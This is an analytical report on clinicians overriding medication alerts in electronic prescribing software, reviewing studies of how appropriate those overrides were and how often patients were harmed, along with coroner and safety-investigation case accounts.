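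At the Saudi academic center in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79.5 percent appropriate. They sampled similar numbers of overrides from most kinds of alert, although about 80 percent of all overrides there concerned duplicate drugs. Weighting each kind by its share of all overrides would raise the proportion judged appropriate to about 87 percent. In a pilot study used to develop the criteria, only 59 percent of overrides were judged appropriate.

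#### What the record and hindsight can distort

Reviewers judge overrides after the event and may know what happened to the patient. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides in the Intensive Care* (2018) included later events in its criteria. If a patient was continuing a drug from home, the reviewers counted the override as inappropriate when the record showed a possible bad reaction to the drug during the hospital stay. The prescriber could not have known about a reaction that came after the override.

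A record can also omit what the prescriber knew. In the Boston-area practices, prescribers gave "other" as their reason for 80 overrides without explaining further. Reviewers found a possible justification in the notes for 70 of them. For the remaining ten, the prescriber may have had no good reason, or a good one that nobody wrote down. Researchers can ask prescribers directly, as Bell and colleagues did in London after watching them work, but this is practical only for small numbers of alerts.

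### Verdicts by type of alert

In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers judged 29.4 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 0 to 95 percent for interaction alerts and from 43.9 to 88.8 percent for dose alerts. Among other types, it was 63.4 to 100 percent for allergy alerts, 27 to 87.5 percent for kidney-function alerts, and 14.3 to 57 percent for alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for older patients.

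Some of these limits are unreliable. The 0 percent for interaction alerts comes from only 15 overrides in the intensive care study, all of which prescribers had labeled "inaccurate warning". The review lists 85 percent for the dose alerts in that study, but the study itself reports 21 of 30, or 70 percent. The lower limit for kidney-function alerts is also too high. The review's own table includes a study with 12 percent, and *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found only 2.2 percent.

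Nanji and colleagues studied several kinds of alert over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Reviewers judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate, and Poly and colleagues give 62 percent for interaction alerts alone. The figure was 98 percent for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5 percent for allergy alerts, but only 26.4 percent for alerts based on the patient's age. In an earlier study of outpatients, also led by Nanji, about 53 percent of all overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues list 92 percent for allergy alerts in that study and 12 percent for interaction alerts.

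That 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the 68.2 percent in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which Nanji co-wrote and which covered outpatients in the same three years. The outpatient study may have used stricter criteria or a different sample, or the review may have miscopied the figure.

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports the most favorable assessment of interaction overrides in the United States. An expert panel judged 95.6 percent of overrides in Boston primary care in late 2000 appropriate. Its reasons included that the interaction was not clinically significant or that the patient already tolerated the combination. The panel considered 40.6 percent of the alerts invalid for the situation in which they appeared.

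Fewer reviews cover dose alerts, and their results also differ. Poly and colleagues list two intensive care studies by Wong and colleagues from overlapping months of 2016 and 2017. Reviewers approved 88.8 percent of dose overrides in one and 43.9 percent in the other. In the Saudi study, pharmacists approved 32 of 36. They also found that 14 of the 36 alerts should not have appeared under the software's own rules, which made those alerts easy to dismiss correctly. Only two of 37 interaction alerts had that fault, but the pharmacists still approved 31 of the 37 overrides. An interaction alert can follow the software's rules and still not justify changing the patient's treatment.

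### Opposite verdicts on similar alerts

O'Sullivan and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that between 3.2 percent and more than 90 percent of interaction alert overrides were inappropriate. The low end matches the share of overrides after which Leuven's pharmacists recommended a change. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) report a result near the high end in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides in a newly implemented commercial*, a study of more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 45.4 percent of all overrides appropriate, but only 0.5 percent of overrides of high-priority alerts. Both extremes therefore concern interactions that experts had singled out as especially serious.

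| Study | Overridden alerts reviewed | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | "Very severe" interactions, hospital in Leuven | 13,867 of 14,320 (97%) |
| *Retrospective descriptive assessment* | Interactions, Saudi hospitals and clinics | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Interactions, Boston-area primary care | 338 of 496 (68%) |
| Edrees and colleagues | All interactions | 45% |
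| Edrees and colleagues | High-priority interactions | 0.5% |
| *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* | Interactions that prescribers called inaccurate, intensive care | 0 of 15 (0%) |

Much of the spread comes from reviewers asking different questions. At Leuven, pharmacists decided whether to advise a physician to change something that day. They had one half-time post for about 23 reviews per working day, so they may have let doubtful cases pass. Reviewers in the intensive care study asked whether the interaction put the patient at any risk of harm, however rare. By that standard, almost no override of a high-priority alert could be appropriate, because experts give a drug pair high priority when they consider it dangerous for nearly everyone.

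The effect is clearest for drugs that prolong the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. Taking two such drugs together can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Leuven's pharmacists reviewed 3,959 overrides of alerts about these combinations and recommended a change in 146 (3.7 percent), because the patient's QT interval was prolonged or because the record showed no QT measurement taken while the patient was on both drugs. In the intensive care study, most of the 15 interaction overrides also involved QT prolongation, and the reviewers judged all 15 inappropriate. They acknowledged that prescribers might have relied on the close monitoring in intensive care, but thought some risk remained. The patients also differed, since the Leuven study excluded the critically ill.

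The number of overrides judged to be mistakes also depends on the quality of the alerts. Many of Leuven's alerts appeared when a patient was only switching anticoagulants, so overriding them was nearly always right. The software in the Boston-area practices had fewer such alerts because experts had spent years cutting back its rules.

Removing false alerts can make prescribers look worse even when their behavior stays the same. In the example of 1,000 orders, suppose the hospital removes 90 of the 99 false alerts and keeps all nine true ones. The careless prescriber still dismisses 92 percent of alerts at random, but the share of those overrides that are appropriate falls from 92 percent to 50 percent. The lower share of appropriate overrides in the Boston-area practices than at Leuven is therefore weak evidence that the Boston-area prescribers were less careful.

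### What "will monitor" is worth

Under many criteria, a promise to monitor the patient counts as a good reason for overriding an interaction alert. In the Boston-area practices, prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496 overrides. Reviewers judged the drug combination acceptable in 121 of these, then searched those patients' records for the monitoring test. They found that the prescriber had monitored the patient in 43 cases, or 36 percent. Prescribers who promised to adjust the dose did so, or monitored the patient instead, in 21 of 35 cases.

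Some patients may have had a test elsewhere that did not reach the record. But the time limits were generous, since a clotting test counted as monitoring if the prescriber ordered it within three weeks of the override. If a patient on warfarin started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a test in the third week would have counted, though the antibiotic could have caused bleeding well before then.

The reviewers judged whether an override was appropriate from the drug pair, and did not change their verdict if the prescriber never took the promised action. Across all the stated reasons, they found that prescribers had taken that action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If follow-through were also required, the share of overrides judged appropriate would fall from 68 to 43 percent.

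Making follow-up tests easier to order might help. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, looked at the menus of reasons that software offers and found that by choosing many of them, the prescriber commits to a future action and must remember to take it. They recommended alerts that let the prescriber act immediately. But the software in the Boston-area practices already let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert, so the extra step of ordering a test later cannot fully explain why so many tests were missing.

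"Patient has already tolerated combination" was accurate more often in those practices. Reviewers checked whether the patient had taken the newer drug for at least five half-lives, roughly the time a drug needs to reach a steady level in the body, and found this was true in 63 of 78 cases. This check rules out patients who have just started the drug, but it does not show that anyone looked for side effects. Cho and colleagues found a similar reason much less convincing for kidney-function alerts. In 180 of 250 overrides, prescribers wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers judged only 58 of those 180 appropriate.

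### Blank fields and "inaccurate" warnings

The pharmacists who graded override reasons at the six Veterans Affairs centers used a fairly strict standard, which required the prescriber to show awareness of the interaction and say what measures would limit the harm. Many overrides failed because the reason field was blank, but even when prescribers gave a written reason for overriding a critical interaction alert, only about 43 percent of the overrides met the standard. "Patient has been taking combination" failed unless the prescriber added that the patient had had no problems, because a pharmacist would otherwise have to call and ask.

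Some of the reasons may have been written for a different alert, because when one order session produced several alerts, the Veterans Affairs software prompted for a single comment and attached it to all of them. Prescribers may also have seen little point in typing an explanation when colleagues could read the patient's full record. Wright and colleagues found that prescribers could choose menu reasons that defer to another person, even though other users often cannot see the reason.

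A menu of override reasons does not guarantee better information. At the Saudi center, which offered a menu, prescribers selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 percent of all overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4 percent. They also typed their own reason 13,461 times, but 68 percent of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". These strings are fairly good evidence that some prescribers treated the field as an obstacle, but much weaker evidence about whether those prescribers had read the alert or whether the order was safe.

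An override reason that prescribers rarely choose can be more informative. In the intensive care study, prescribers could select "inaccurate warning" from a menu or give no reason. They selected "inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1 percent, and only 22 of 493 prescribers used it even once. The reviewers examined the 93 cases that involved doses, interactions or allergies. Prescribers were right about 21 of the 30 dose alerts. Some of these alerts did not account for the patient's dialysis, and others applied a weight-based limit to a drug that the hospital did not dose by weight. A hospital could use such complaints to correct its dose rules.

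For the 15 interaction alerts, the prescribers and the reviewers seem to have meant different things by "inaccurate". The prescribers may have meant that the danger was remote because staff were watching the patient's heart closely. The reviewers called an alert inaccurate only if the interaction it described could not happen. Their example was an alert about taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with an antacid, which would be inaccurate if the patient was getting ciprofloxacin through a vein, because the antacid hinders its absorption only when the patient takes both by mouth.

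## How often does harm follow an override?

Most of the research that follows patients after an override comes from intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Reviewers there linked an injury to fewer than 4% of the overrides after which the patient received the drug. The rate is low partly because most of the overridden alerts were for orders that posed no real hazard, and partly because pharmacists, nurses or prescribers later stop many of the dangerous orders.

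### Six intensive care units

The largest of these studies covered six adult intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017, after the hospital switched to Epic. Patients in intensive care take many high-risk drugs and often have failing organs, so drug injuries are more common there than on other wards. The researchers included only the types of alert they considered frequent or dangerous, which left 2,448 overrides from 712 admissions. Of these, 1,806 concerned interactions, only 41 concerned doses, and the rest concerned allergies, kidney function or age. Two pharmacists judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate.

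Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. One reviewer searched their records from the period when the drug was on order for the kind of injury the alert had warned about. Two others, who did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate, decided whether the drug was responsible. They found 56 adverse drug events, or 3.4 per 100 of these overrides.

The reviewers called an event definite if only the drug could have caused it, and possible if it might have had another cause, such as confusion in a patient who was already critically ill. Only four of the 56 events were definite. Three of those followed alerts about a recorded allergy to the drug, so at most one definite injury followed an override of a dose or interaction alert.

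The researchers also called the 52 possible events "potential", though that term usually refers to errors that did no harm.

The count also included QT intervals above 500 milliseconds, which made up 36 of the 56 adverse drug events. An interval that long is a warning sign, but the patient may feel nothing and come to no harm. Without those 36 events, the rate falls to about 1.2 per 100.

### Events after appropriate overrides

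Poly and colleagues list the rates for each type of alert in this study:

| Type of alert | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| Age | 0 | 11.1 |
| Published overall rate | 2.74 | 16.5 |

Inappropriate overrides had the higher rate for every type, and their overall rate was six times as high. But each overall rate is an unweighted average of the five rates above it, so the 41 dose overrides, which led to four events in all, count as much as the 1,806 interaction overrides. Multiplying the overall rates by the number of overrides would give the wrong number of events.

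The separate rates give a better idea of how many events followed appropriate overrides. Suppose patients receive both drugs after 1,000 overridden interaction alerts. Reviewers in this study judged 82 percent of interaction overrides appropriate, so about 820 would be appropriate and 180 inappropriate. At the rates in the table, about 16 events would follow the appropriate overrides and 21 the inappropriate ones. Over 40 percent of the events would therefore follow appropriate overrides, despite their much lower event rate.

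For the other types of alert, nearly all the events followed inappropriate overrides, which somewhat lowers the share that followed appropriate ones. That share also depends on how many patients received each type of drug. Allowing for both, between a third and a half of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate.

An appropriate override can still lead to harm, because the best drug for a patient can also injure them. Reading alerts more carefully would not prevent such injuries unless prescribers also gave up treatment that reviewers considered justified.

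### Overrides of high-dose alerts

The main study included very few dose alerts, so a second study in the same six units is more informative about them. In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) examined 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts, most of which were triggered by a dose at least 5 percent above the stored daily maximum. They judged 1,259 of the overrides appropriate and 159 inappropriate.

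Patients received the drug after only 13 percent of the inappropriate overrides (20 of 159), compared with 63 percent of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist, a nurse or the prescriber noticed the other errors before the drug was given. Fifteen of the overrides appear to have involved entry errors, such as an extra zero or a dose entered per kilogram instead of as a total. In each case the prescriber dismissed a correct warning, but none of the injuries in the study appears to have come from one of these errors.

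The reviewers found 11 adverse drug events, four of them definite, and no deaths due to the drugs. Ten events followed appropriate overrides and one followed an inappropriate override. The rates were 1.3 and 5.0 per 100 overrides after which the patient received the drug, but this fourfold difference depends on a single event. Wong and colleagues report it as highly significant (p < 0.001), but Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts. If the two kinds of override were equally risky, at least one of the 11 events would still follow an inappropriate override about a quarter of the time by chance.

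Wong and colleagues describe all ten events after appropriate overrides as non-preventable. This follows largely from their judgment that the overrides were appropriate, since an event with no error behind it counts as non-preventable. Five of the ten involved drugs the patients already took at home, including sedatives and morphine. In some cases the staff responded by lowering the dose, so a lower dose from the start might have prevented the event. Critically ill patients may become more sensitive to a familiar dose, so "patient tolerated before" is weaker reassurance for them.

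Reviewers approved about twice as large a share of dose overrides in the high-dose study as in the main one, partly because the mix of drugs was different. Three-quarters of the main study's 41 dose overrides were for benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The high-dose study covered 139 drugs, and its most common alert was for insulin infusions, where reviewers judged all 262 overrides appropriate. The reviewers' criteria probably differed too. Lorazepam was the most common drug among the main study's 41 overrides, yet reviewers in the high-dose study approved all 70 overrides for it.

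### Two earlier counts

Wong, Amato and colleagues, in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, studied 47,449 overrides of interaction, allergy, kidney-function and age alerts in the hospital's intensive care units before the switch to Epic. They found seven adverse drug events in a sample of 366 overrides after which the patient received the drug, or about 1.9 per 100. Dividing the seven events by all 47,449 overrides would understate the rate, because the researchers looked for injuries only in the sample.

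As part of their comparison of the hospital's old and new software, Wong and colleagues checked overrides of alerts about drug combinations that the new software classed as contraindicated, meaning that patients should not take them together. Prescribers in three of the units overrode 73 of these alerts in the last three months of 2015. Patients received both drugs after 43 of those overrides, and the researchers found no adverse drug events in those 43 cases.

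This is weak evidence that such combinations are safe. The researchers added the check after planning the main comparison, and a single pharmacist reviewed the records. Twenty of the 43 alerts were for statins, which can damage muscle when another drug raises their level in the blood. That damage usually takes longer to appear than a stay in intensive care. Only 12 of the original 73 alerts were for combinations that the hospital's experts had considered dangerous enough to block in the old software.

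The four results fit together better than they seem to at first:

| Study | Overrides after which patients received the drug | Events | Rate per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, selected alerts of five types | 1,636 | 56 | 3.4 (2.6 to 4.4) |
| High-dose alerts | 811 | 11 | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.4) |
| Earlier study, four types of alert | 366 | 7 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.9) |
| Contraindicated combinations | 43 | 0 | 0 (0 to 8.2) |

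The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every override as independent even though many patients had several. With only 43 cases, there would be no events about 42 percent of the time even if the true rate were 2 per 100. The gap between the main study and the high-dose study is hard to explain by chance, but the QT readings account for it. Without them, the main study's rate is 1.2, close to the 1.4 for high doses.

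Rates of harm after overridden allergy alerts fall in a similar range. A review that AHRQ summarizes found four studies that looked at outcomes, and adverse drug events followed 0 to 6 percent of overrides. Poly and colleagues attribute 22 serious adverse drug events over three months to overridden interaction alerts, but their own table lists the study they cite as one of allergy alerts.

### Does the inappropriate override cause the harm?

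In the main study, the odds of an adverse drug event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one, with adjustment for age, sex and a score for organ failure. The published 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.63 to 7.71. That is narrower than 56 events can support. The uncertainty in an odds ratio depends mainly on how many events each group has:

standard error of log(odds ratio) ≥ √(1/a + 1/b)

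Here a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. Even at its smallest, with the 56 events split evenly, the standard error would be 0.27 and the interval would run from about 3.6 to 10.4. A real difference is still likely, but its size is much less certain than it appears from the published figures.

The difference may also come partly from the patients. Reviewers judging overrides of QT alerts considered, among other things, the patient's QT interval before treatment. If two patients receive the same pair of drugs, and one starts with an interval of 490 milliseconds and the other with 420, reviewers are more likely to call the first patient's override inappropriate. That patient also needs an increase of only a little over 10 milliseconds to be counted as having an adverse drug event, while the other needs more than 80. The first patient would therefore be more likely to have an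 event even if the drugs affected both equally. The adjustment did not include the starting QT interval, although about 87 percent of the interaction overrides concerned QT prolongation.

Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care. Injuries from the drugs may have lengthened some stays. But sicker patients take more drugs and stay longer anyway, which gives reviewers more days in which to find an event.

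None of the four studies compared these patients with similar ones whose prescribers heeded the same alert, so it is unknown how many of the injuries would have been avoided. If a prescriber heeds an alert and doesn't give an agitated patient haloperidol, a sedating drug that can prolong the QT interval, the patient still needs treatment, and the alternatives have their own risks.

In the best case, heeding interaction alerts would have reduced the event rate after inappropriate overrides from 11.4 per 100 to 2.0, the rate after appropriate ones. About 18 percent of interaction overrides were inappropriate, so this would have avoided roughly 1.7 events per 100 overrides. Prescribers would have needed to reconsider about 60 overrides to avoid one event, which would most likely have been a long QT reading.

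The main study could also understate how often harm occurs, because the researchers followed patients only until they left the hospital, relied on what staff wrote down, and looked only for injuries that matched the alert. But they chose alerts that seemed important, so the rate of harm across all overrides in those units may be lower. Their figures are also hard to apply to clinics, where patients take tablets at home and may not have an electrocardiogram for months. Close monitoring in intensive care reveals more drug effects, but it also lets staff act before those effects become serious.

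### The estimated national cost

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, estimated that inappropriate overrides led to about 196,600 adverse drug events among US hospital inpatients in 2014, and that treating these events cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion. Both estimates come from a model that starts with orders at one hospital.

The model used a random sample of 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's, who had about 40 drug orders each. Slight and colleagues scaled this up to the 29.7 million adult hospital discharges in the United States that year, using three versions of a regression model. The basic version gave 78.8 million alerts. With further figures from published research, they estimated that prescribers had inappropriately overridden 5.5 million of them. The rest of the calculation amounts to this:

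5.5 million inappropriate overrides × about 3.6 events per 100 = about 196,600 events

196,600 events × about $4,400 to $9,200 each = $871 million to $1.8 billion

The range in the final cost reflects two different prices for treating one event and leaves out the uncertainty in the earlier steps, which is probably larger. The total would double if hospitals elsewhere show twice as many alerts per order, or halve if their prescribers make half as many mistakes. It is equally sensitive to the event rate. Using the main study's 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate interaction overrides, and assuming that patients receive every drug, would more than triple the estimate. Counting only the definite injuries would cut it sharply.

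The model also assumes that the override caused the events, which none of the studies of patients could show. The cost is therefore not an estimate of what hospitals would save if prescribers followed more alerts.

Slight and colleagues also estimated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours, worth $16.9 million, responding to the 78.8 million alerts, or about eight seconds per alert. This estimate does not include any injuries the alerts would cause if seeing so many made prescribers less careful with the next one.

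### Do alerts prevent harm at all?

Studies of overrides start with alerts that failed to change an order. To find out whether alerts protect patients, researchers need to compare patients treated with and without them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 such studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Most compared a hospital before and after it introduced or changed an alert. Prescribing improved in 58 of the studies.

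Prescribing improved in five of ten studies of interaction alerts and in six of seven studies of dose-range alerts, which check a dose against a range. These counts include only studies in which the effect of a single alert type could be isolated. But the six favorable dose-range studies were not randomized, and the one randomized trial of dose-range alerts found no effect.

Across the review, studies with weaker designs reported better results more often. Fifty of the 56 non-randomized studies found that prescribing improved, compared with eight of the 13 randomized trials. Only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes, for example by observing a full year before and after the alert began. The trials had faults too, and only two of the 13 clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. Bell and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing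 results.

Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. The review's abstract gives the number as ten, but its results describe 11. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter hospital stay. Two found no significant effect. In another, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged doctors to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, though the rate stayed within limits the researchers considered acceptable. The last was a trial that researchers stopped early after a near-blocking alert for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

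Only two randomized trials in the review found a benefit for patients. One tested interaction alerts adapted for Dutch intensive care units, and the other found a lower risk of injury. Several of the favorable results concerned prescribing for older people or patients with poor kidney function, so we can learn little from them about ordinary dose and interaction alerts. The 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed covered only interaction alerts, and just five of its 44 studies measured clinical outcomes.

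AHRQ's rapid review reached a similar conclusion from 27 earlier reviews. It found moderate-strength evidence that ordering software with alerts reduces medication errors. It rated the evidence for a reduction in adverse drug events as low in one place and very low in another. The moderate rating seems generous for the comparison with paper orders, which rests on a pooled odds ratio of 0.74 from two studies with a combined sample of 88. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 1.79, which includes a large reduction in errors, no effect, and a large increase.

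Other reviews in the AHRQ report give conflicting estimates of patient harm. One combined two studies and found 48 percent fewer adverse drug events with electronic prescribing. Another combined five studies and found no significant effect, with an interval ranging from a four-fifths reduction in harm to an eightfold increase. A third review, which AHRQ rated poor in quality, covered software aimed at drug interactions and found two studies that measured clinical outcomes. One was a randomized trial that found no significant improvement, and the other reported an improvement without testing it statistically.

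Comparisons with paper orders also can't isolate the effect of alerts, because ordering software can reduce errors by making prescriptions legible and offering standard doses. Evidence that better alerts help comes from comparing two versions of the software. In two studies with a combined sample of 630, improved alerts and other decision support reduced the odds of a medication error by 15 percent compared with standard versions, with an interval of 3 to 26 percent.

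AHRQ concluded that nobody can yet estimate the net benefit of these systems. Some studies found fewer errors, while others, in different hospitals with different alerts, measured overrides, alert fatigue or new mistakes caused by the software.

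## What happened in cases where an alert was overridden and a patient was hurt?

Doctors, coroners and safety investigators have published a few detailed accounts of patients who were harmed after somebody overrode an alert. These accounts can show, step by step, how a dismissed warning leads to an injury, but not how often that happens, because investigators look at cases in which somebody was hurt and not at those in which a doctor dismissed the same alert and the patient was unharmed.

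*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), a report by England's patient safety investigator, HSSIB, found that formal reporting does not reliably capture safety problems with prescribing software. Hospitals often rely on informal networks to hear about them, so adding up the known cases would not give a reliable total.

*Alert Fatigue*, a US primer, says that adding alerts can make harm more likely because of alert fatigue. A case supports this claim only if the software showed a correct alert that the prescriber could have acted on, and the prescriber missed it because of the other alerts. Few published cases clearly meet both conditions.

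### A hundred allergy alerts for one child

In *A clinical case of electronic health record drug alert fatigue*, Carspecken, Sharek and colleagues (2013) blame a child's complications in intensive care on a long series of alerts that had no basis in evidence. The alerts were about an allergy, so the case is only a comparison for dose and interaction alerts. The patient was a two-year-old boy at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California, according to HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue*. He had breathing trouble and a rash, and his record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Over one month, staff overrode more than 100 alerts about possible cross-reactions with that allergy.

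Many drugs that are not antibiotics, including the common diuretic furosemide, are chemically related to the sulfonamide antibiotics. Software often warns against giving these drugs to people allergic to the antibiotics, although there is little evidence that such people react to them. A US government summary of *A clinical case of electronic health record drug alert fatigue* describes an inappropriate override of an alert about a boy's allergy. Staff probably dismissed this important alert because they had grown used to dismissing false ones about his allergy.

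This fits alert fatigue well, but it points more to the alerts' irrelevance than to their number, since a hundred alerts in a month is only three or four a day. The hospital responded by revising its allergy alerts to match the evidence. But one case cannot show that staff would have heeded the important alert if it had been the first.

### Twenty-two alerts in the wrong patient's record

Paul Lau, 54, had routine knee surgery at Macquarie University Hospital in Sydney on June 18, 2015. He died early the next morning after receiving fentanyl, a powerful opioid, which his anesthetist had meant for another patient. The hospital had introduced its ordering software, TrakCare, less than seven weeks earlier. The acting state coroner, Teresa O'Sullivan (2018), reconstructed the orders almost minute by minute in *Inquest into the death of Paul Lau*.

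At 1:52 p.m. Lau was in the recovery room and the next patient was on the operating table. The anesthetist opened Lau's record to order fluids he had forgotten. At 1:55 he began ordering drugs for the patient on the table, without noticing that Lau's record was still open. He placed 16 orders in three batches over about five minutes. The first batch included a fentanyl pump, which a patient controls with a button. The last included a fentanyl patch of the highest available strength.

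The software displayed 11 alerts after the first batch, six after the second and five after the third. It presented each set together, with the override box already ticked. Each time, the anesthetist chose "consultant's decision" from a menu of reasons, entered his password and carried on.

The coroner's findings do not include the text of the 22 alerts, which appears only in exhibits to the inquest. Some of the alerts probably concerned duplicate orders, because a nurse later found two orders each for acetaminophen and an antibiotic in Lau's record, and the coroner recommended a distinct alert for identical duplicates. An alert specifically about opioid patches is less likely, since the hospital added those after Lau's death. Lau's name was on the screen throughout and was the clearest sign that the drugs were going to the wrong person.

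Reading the alerts might not have shown the anesthetist that he was in the wrong patient's record. The patient on the table had chronic pain, already used a fentanyl patch and took many other drugs, so he would have expected warnings about combining opioids in her record. An alert about duplicate acetaminophen would have been a clearer sign of the mistake if he had not yet ordered any for her.

#### The checks that followed

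The pharmacist who dispensed the patch knew it was the strongest available, and nothing in the record suggested that Lau had taken opioids before. She wrongly believed he was still in surgery, was reluctant to call doctors there, and expected another pharmacist and the ward team to review the order. A different pharmacist reviewed the order for the pump. A recovery nurse started the pump, and she recalled that Lau had rated his pain at seven out of ten beforehand.

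On the ward, two nurses checked the patch against the order and confirmed Lau's name, date of birth and wristband. Everything matched because the order was in his record. One of the nurses had chosen the patch over the opioid tablets, which were also ordered, because she worried about combining tablets with the pump. She did not consider that the patch carried the same danger.

The anesthetist had several more chances to find the error. A nurse called to say that the other patient had no drug orders, and he assumed the software had failed to save them. A ward nurse called about Lau's duplicate orders, and he told her to stop the extra acetaminophen. That evening he visited Lau and saw both the patch and the pump. He assumed that Lau had used patches before surgery and that a colleague had ordered the pump.

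#### What the coroner blamed

The anesthetist accepted primary responsibility and agreed that it was unsafe to override alerts without proper attention. The coroner found that the software had made it easier to order drugs in the wrong record but had not caused the death. In her view, staff missed the error mainly because they persistently failed to think critically, a problem made worse by poor handovers and limited knowledge of opioids. She recommended that the hospital look for safe ways to reduce the number of alerts, rank them, and stop offering a batch override by default.

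The way the software presented the alerts is at least as good an explanation as their number, though 22 are a lot to read during an operation and that may well have contributed. The anesthetist could dismiss 11 alerts about as easily as one, and the software had already ticked the answer. A distracted doctor might have dismissed the alerts even if each batch had contained only one. The case is therefore stronger evidence against pre-ticked batch overrides than against large numbers of alerts.

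Default settings can also cause the error that an alert is supposed to catch. PSNet, a US patient-safety site, describes an error with the epilepsy drug phenytoin at a hospital where the software preselected three doses a day. A commentary on the case discusses overrides and alert fatigue, but the hospital responded by changing the default to one dose a day.

Software can also send alerts to people who have no reason to act on them. *William Stockil* (Andrews, 2024), a coroner's report, describes alerts that a patient's antibiotic prescription at an English hospital was about to end. These were reminders, not warnings about a dose or interaction. They appeared to anyone who opened the patient's record, and the coroner heard that staff who thought them irrelevant to their role may have dismissed them. After a set number of alerts, the software stopped sending them, and the patient went without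 antibiotics until September 5, two days after his last dose. He died the next day, but the coroner found that the gap had probably not contributed to his death.

### A correct interaction alert that a doctor ignored

*A bad combination* (2012) describes a clearer example of a true warning missed among false ones. It is an anonymized case from MDDUS, a British organization that advises and defends doctors. A general practitioner visited a man with diabetes, suspected a urinary infection and prescribed the antibiotic trimethoprim. The man was already taking methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for a spinal disease. Together, the two drugs can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells.

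The practice's software produced an alert about the combination, but the doctor did not routinely pay attention to such alerts because so many were false, which the doctor found "annoying". This is close to a first-hand description of alert fatigue, although the doctor was complaining about false alerts and not simply about the number of alerts.

The override probably did little harm. On the third day, laboratory results showed that trimethoprim was the wrong antibiotic for the infection, and the doctor replaced it. The man still got worse, and eventually needed dialysis and a ventilator. He had a severe shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. An expert consulted by MDDUS thought the man was unlikely to have absorbed much trimethoprim in 48 hours because he had been vomiting. Failing kidneys alone can also let methotrexate build up to a toxic level.

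MDDUS admitted that prescribing the combination was a breach of duty but denied that it had contributed significantly to the illness. MDDUS was defending the doctor, so it had an interest in denying this. The patient's side later dropped the claim. The practice then wrote a protocol to make sure its doctors paid attention to alerts. MDDUS does not mention any attempt to reduce false alerts.

NHS Scotland (2025) reported a recent increase in incidents in which patients taking methotrexate also received trimethoprim or a combination drug containing it. According to its notice, prescribing software in clinics and hospitals does not stop prescribers from ordering both drugs, though the hospital software does record a conflict.

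### A danger the doctors already knew about

Tracy McCarthy died in London in July 2023, aged 50, from the toxic effects of amitriptyline, an antidepressant on which she was dependent. English coroners must write to an organization when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths. The coroner's report to her general practice, *Tracy McCarthy* (Potter, 2024), found that the practice had at one stage prescribed more than the suggested maximum of 150 milligrams a day. The practice's software carried a warning that amitriptyline was not recommended for depression, because an overdose is more likely to be fatal. That warning was about the choice of drug, and Potter does not mention a dose alert.

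One of the practice's doctors told the inquest that the dose was unacceptable and that the drug should have been stopped, but that with this patient it "would have been very hard to do". McCarthy later went into hospital after an overdose of amitriptyline and codeine. The hospital told the practice, but nobody there recorded the risk in her notes. The practice had been issuing her prescriptions daily to limit the danger. After the overdose, a doctor who did not know her well lowered the dose slightly but began giving her 28 days' supply at a time.

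Potter criticized the practice for departing from guidelines and for relying on what a few doctors knew about McCarthy. He did not blame the number of alerts or establish whether anyone had read the software's warning. At least some of the doctors knew about her dependence and the risk of overdose, and the difficulty was getting her off the drug, so fewer alerts would probably have made no difference.

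### Similar harm without an alert

Later checks can fail in much the same way when the software shows no alert. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, describes a four-year-old girl named Felicity who needed 1,500 units of dalteparin, a blood thinner, twice a day. The doctor selected a 15,000-unit syringe in the ordering software, meant to change the dose but forgot, and the software did not identify the error.

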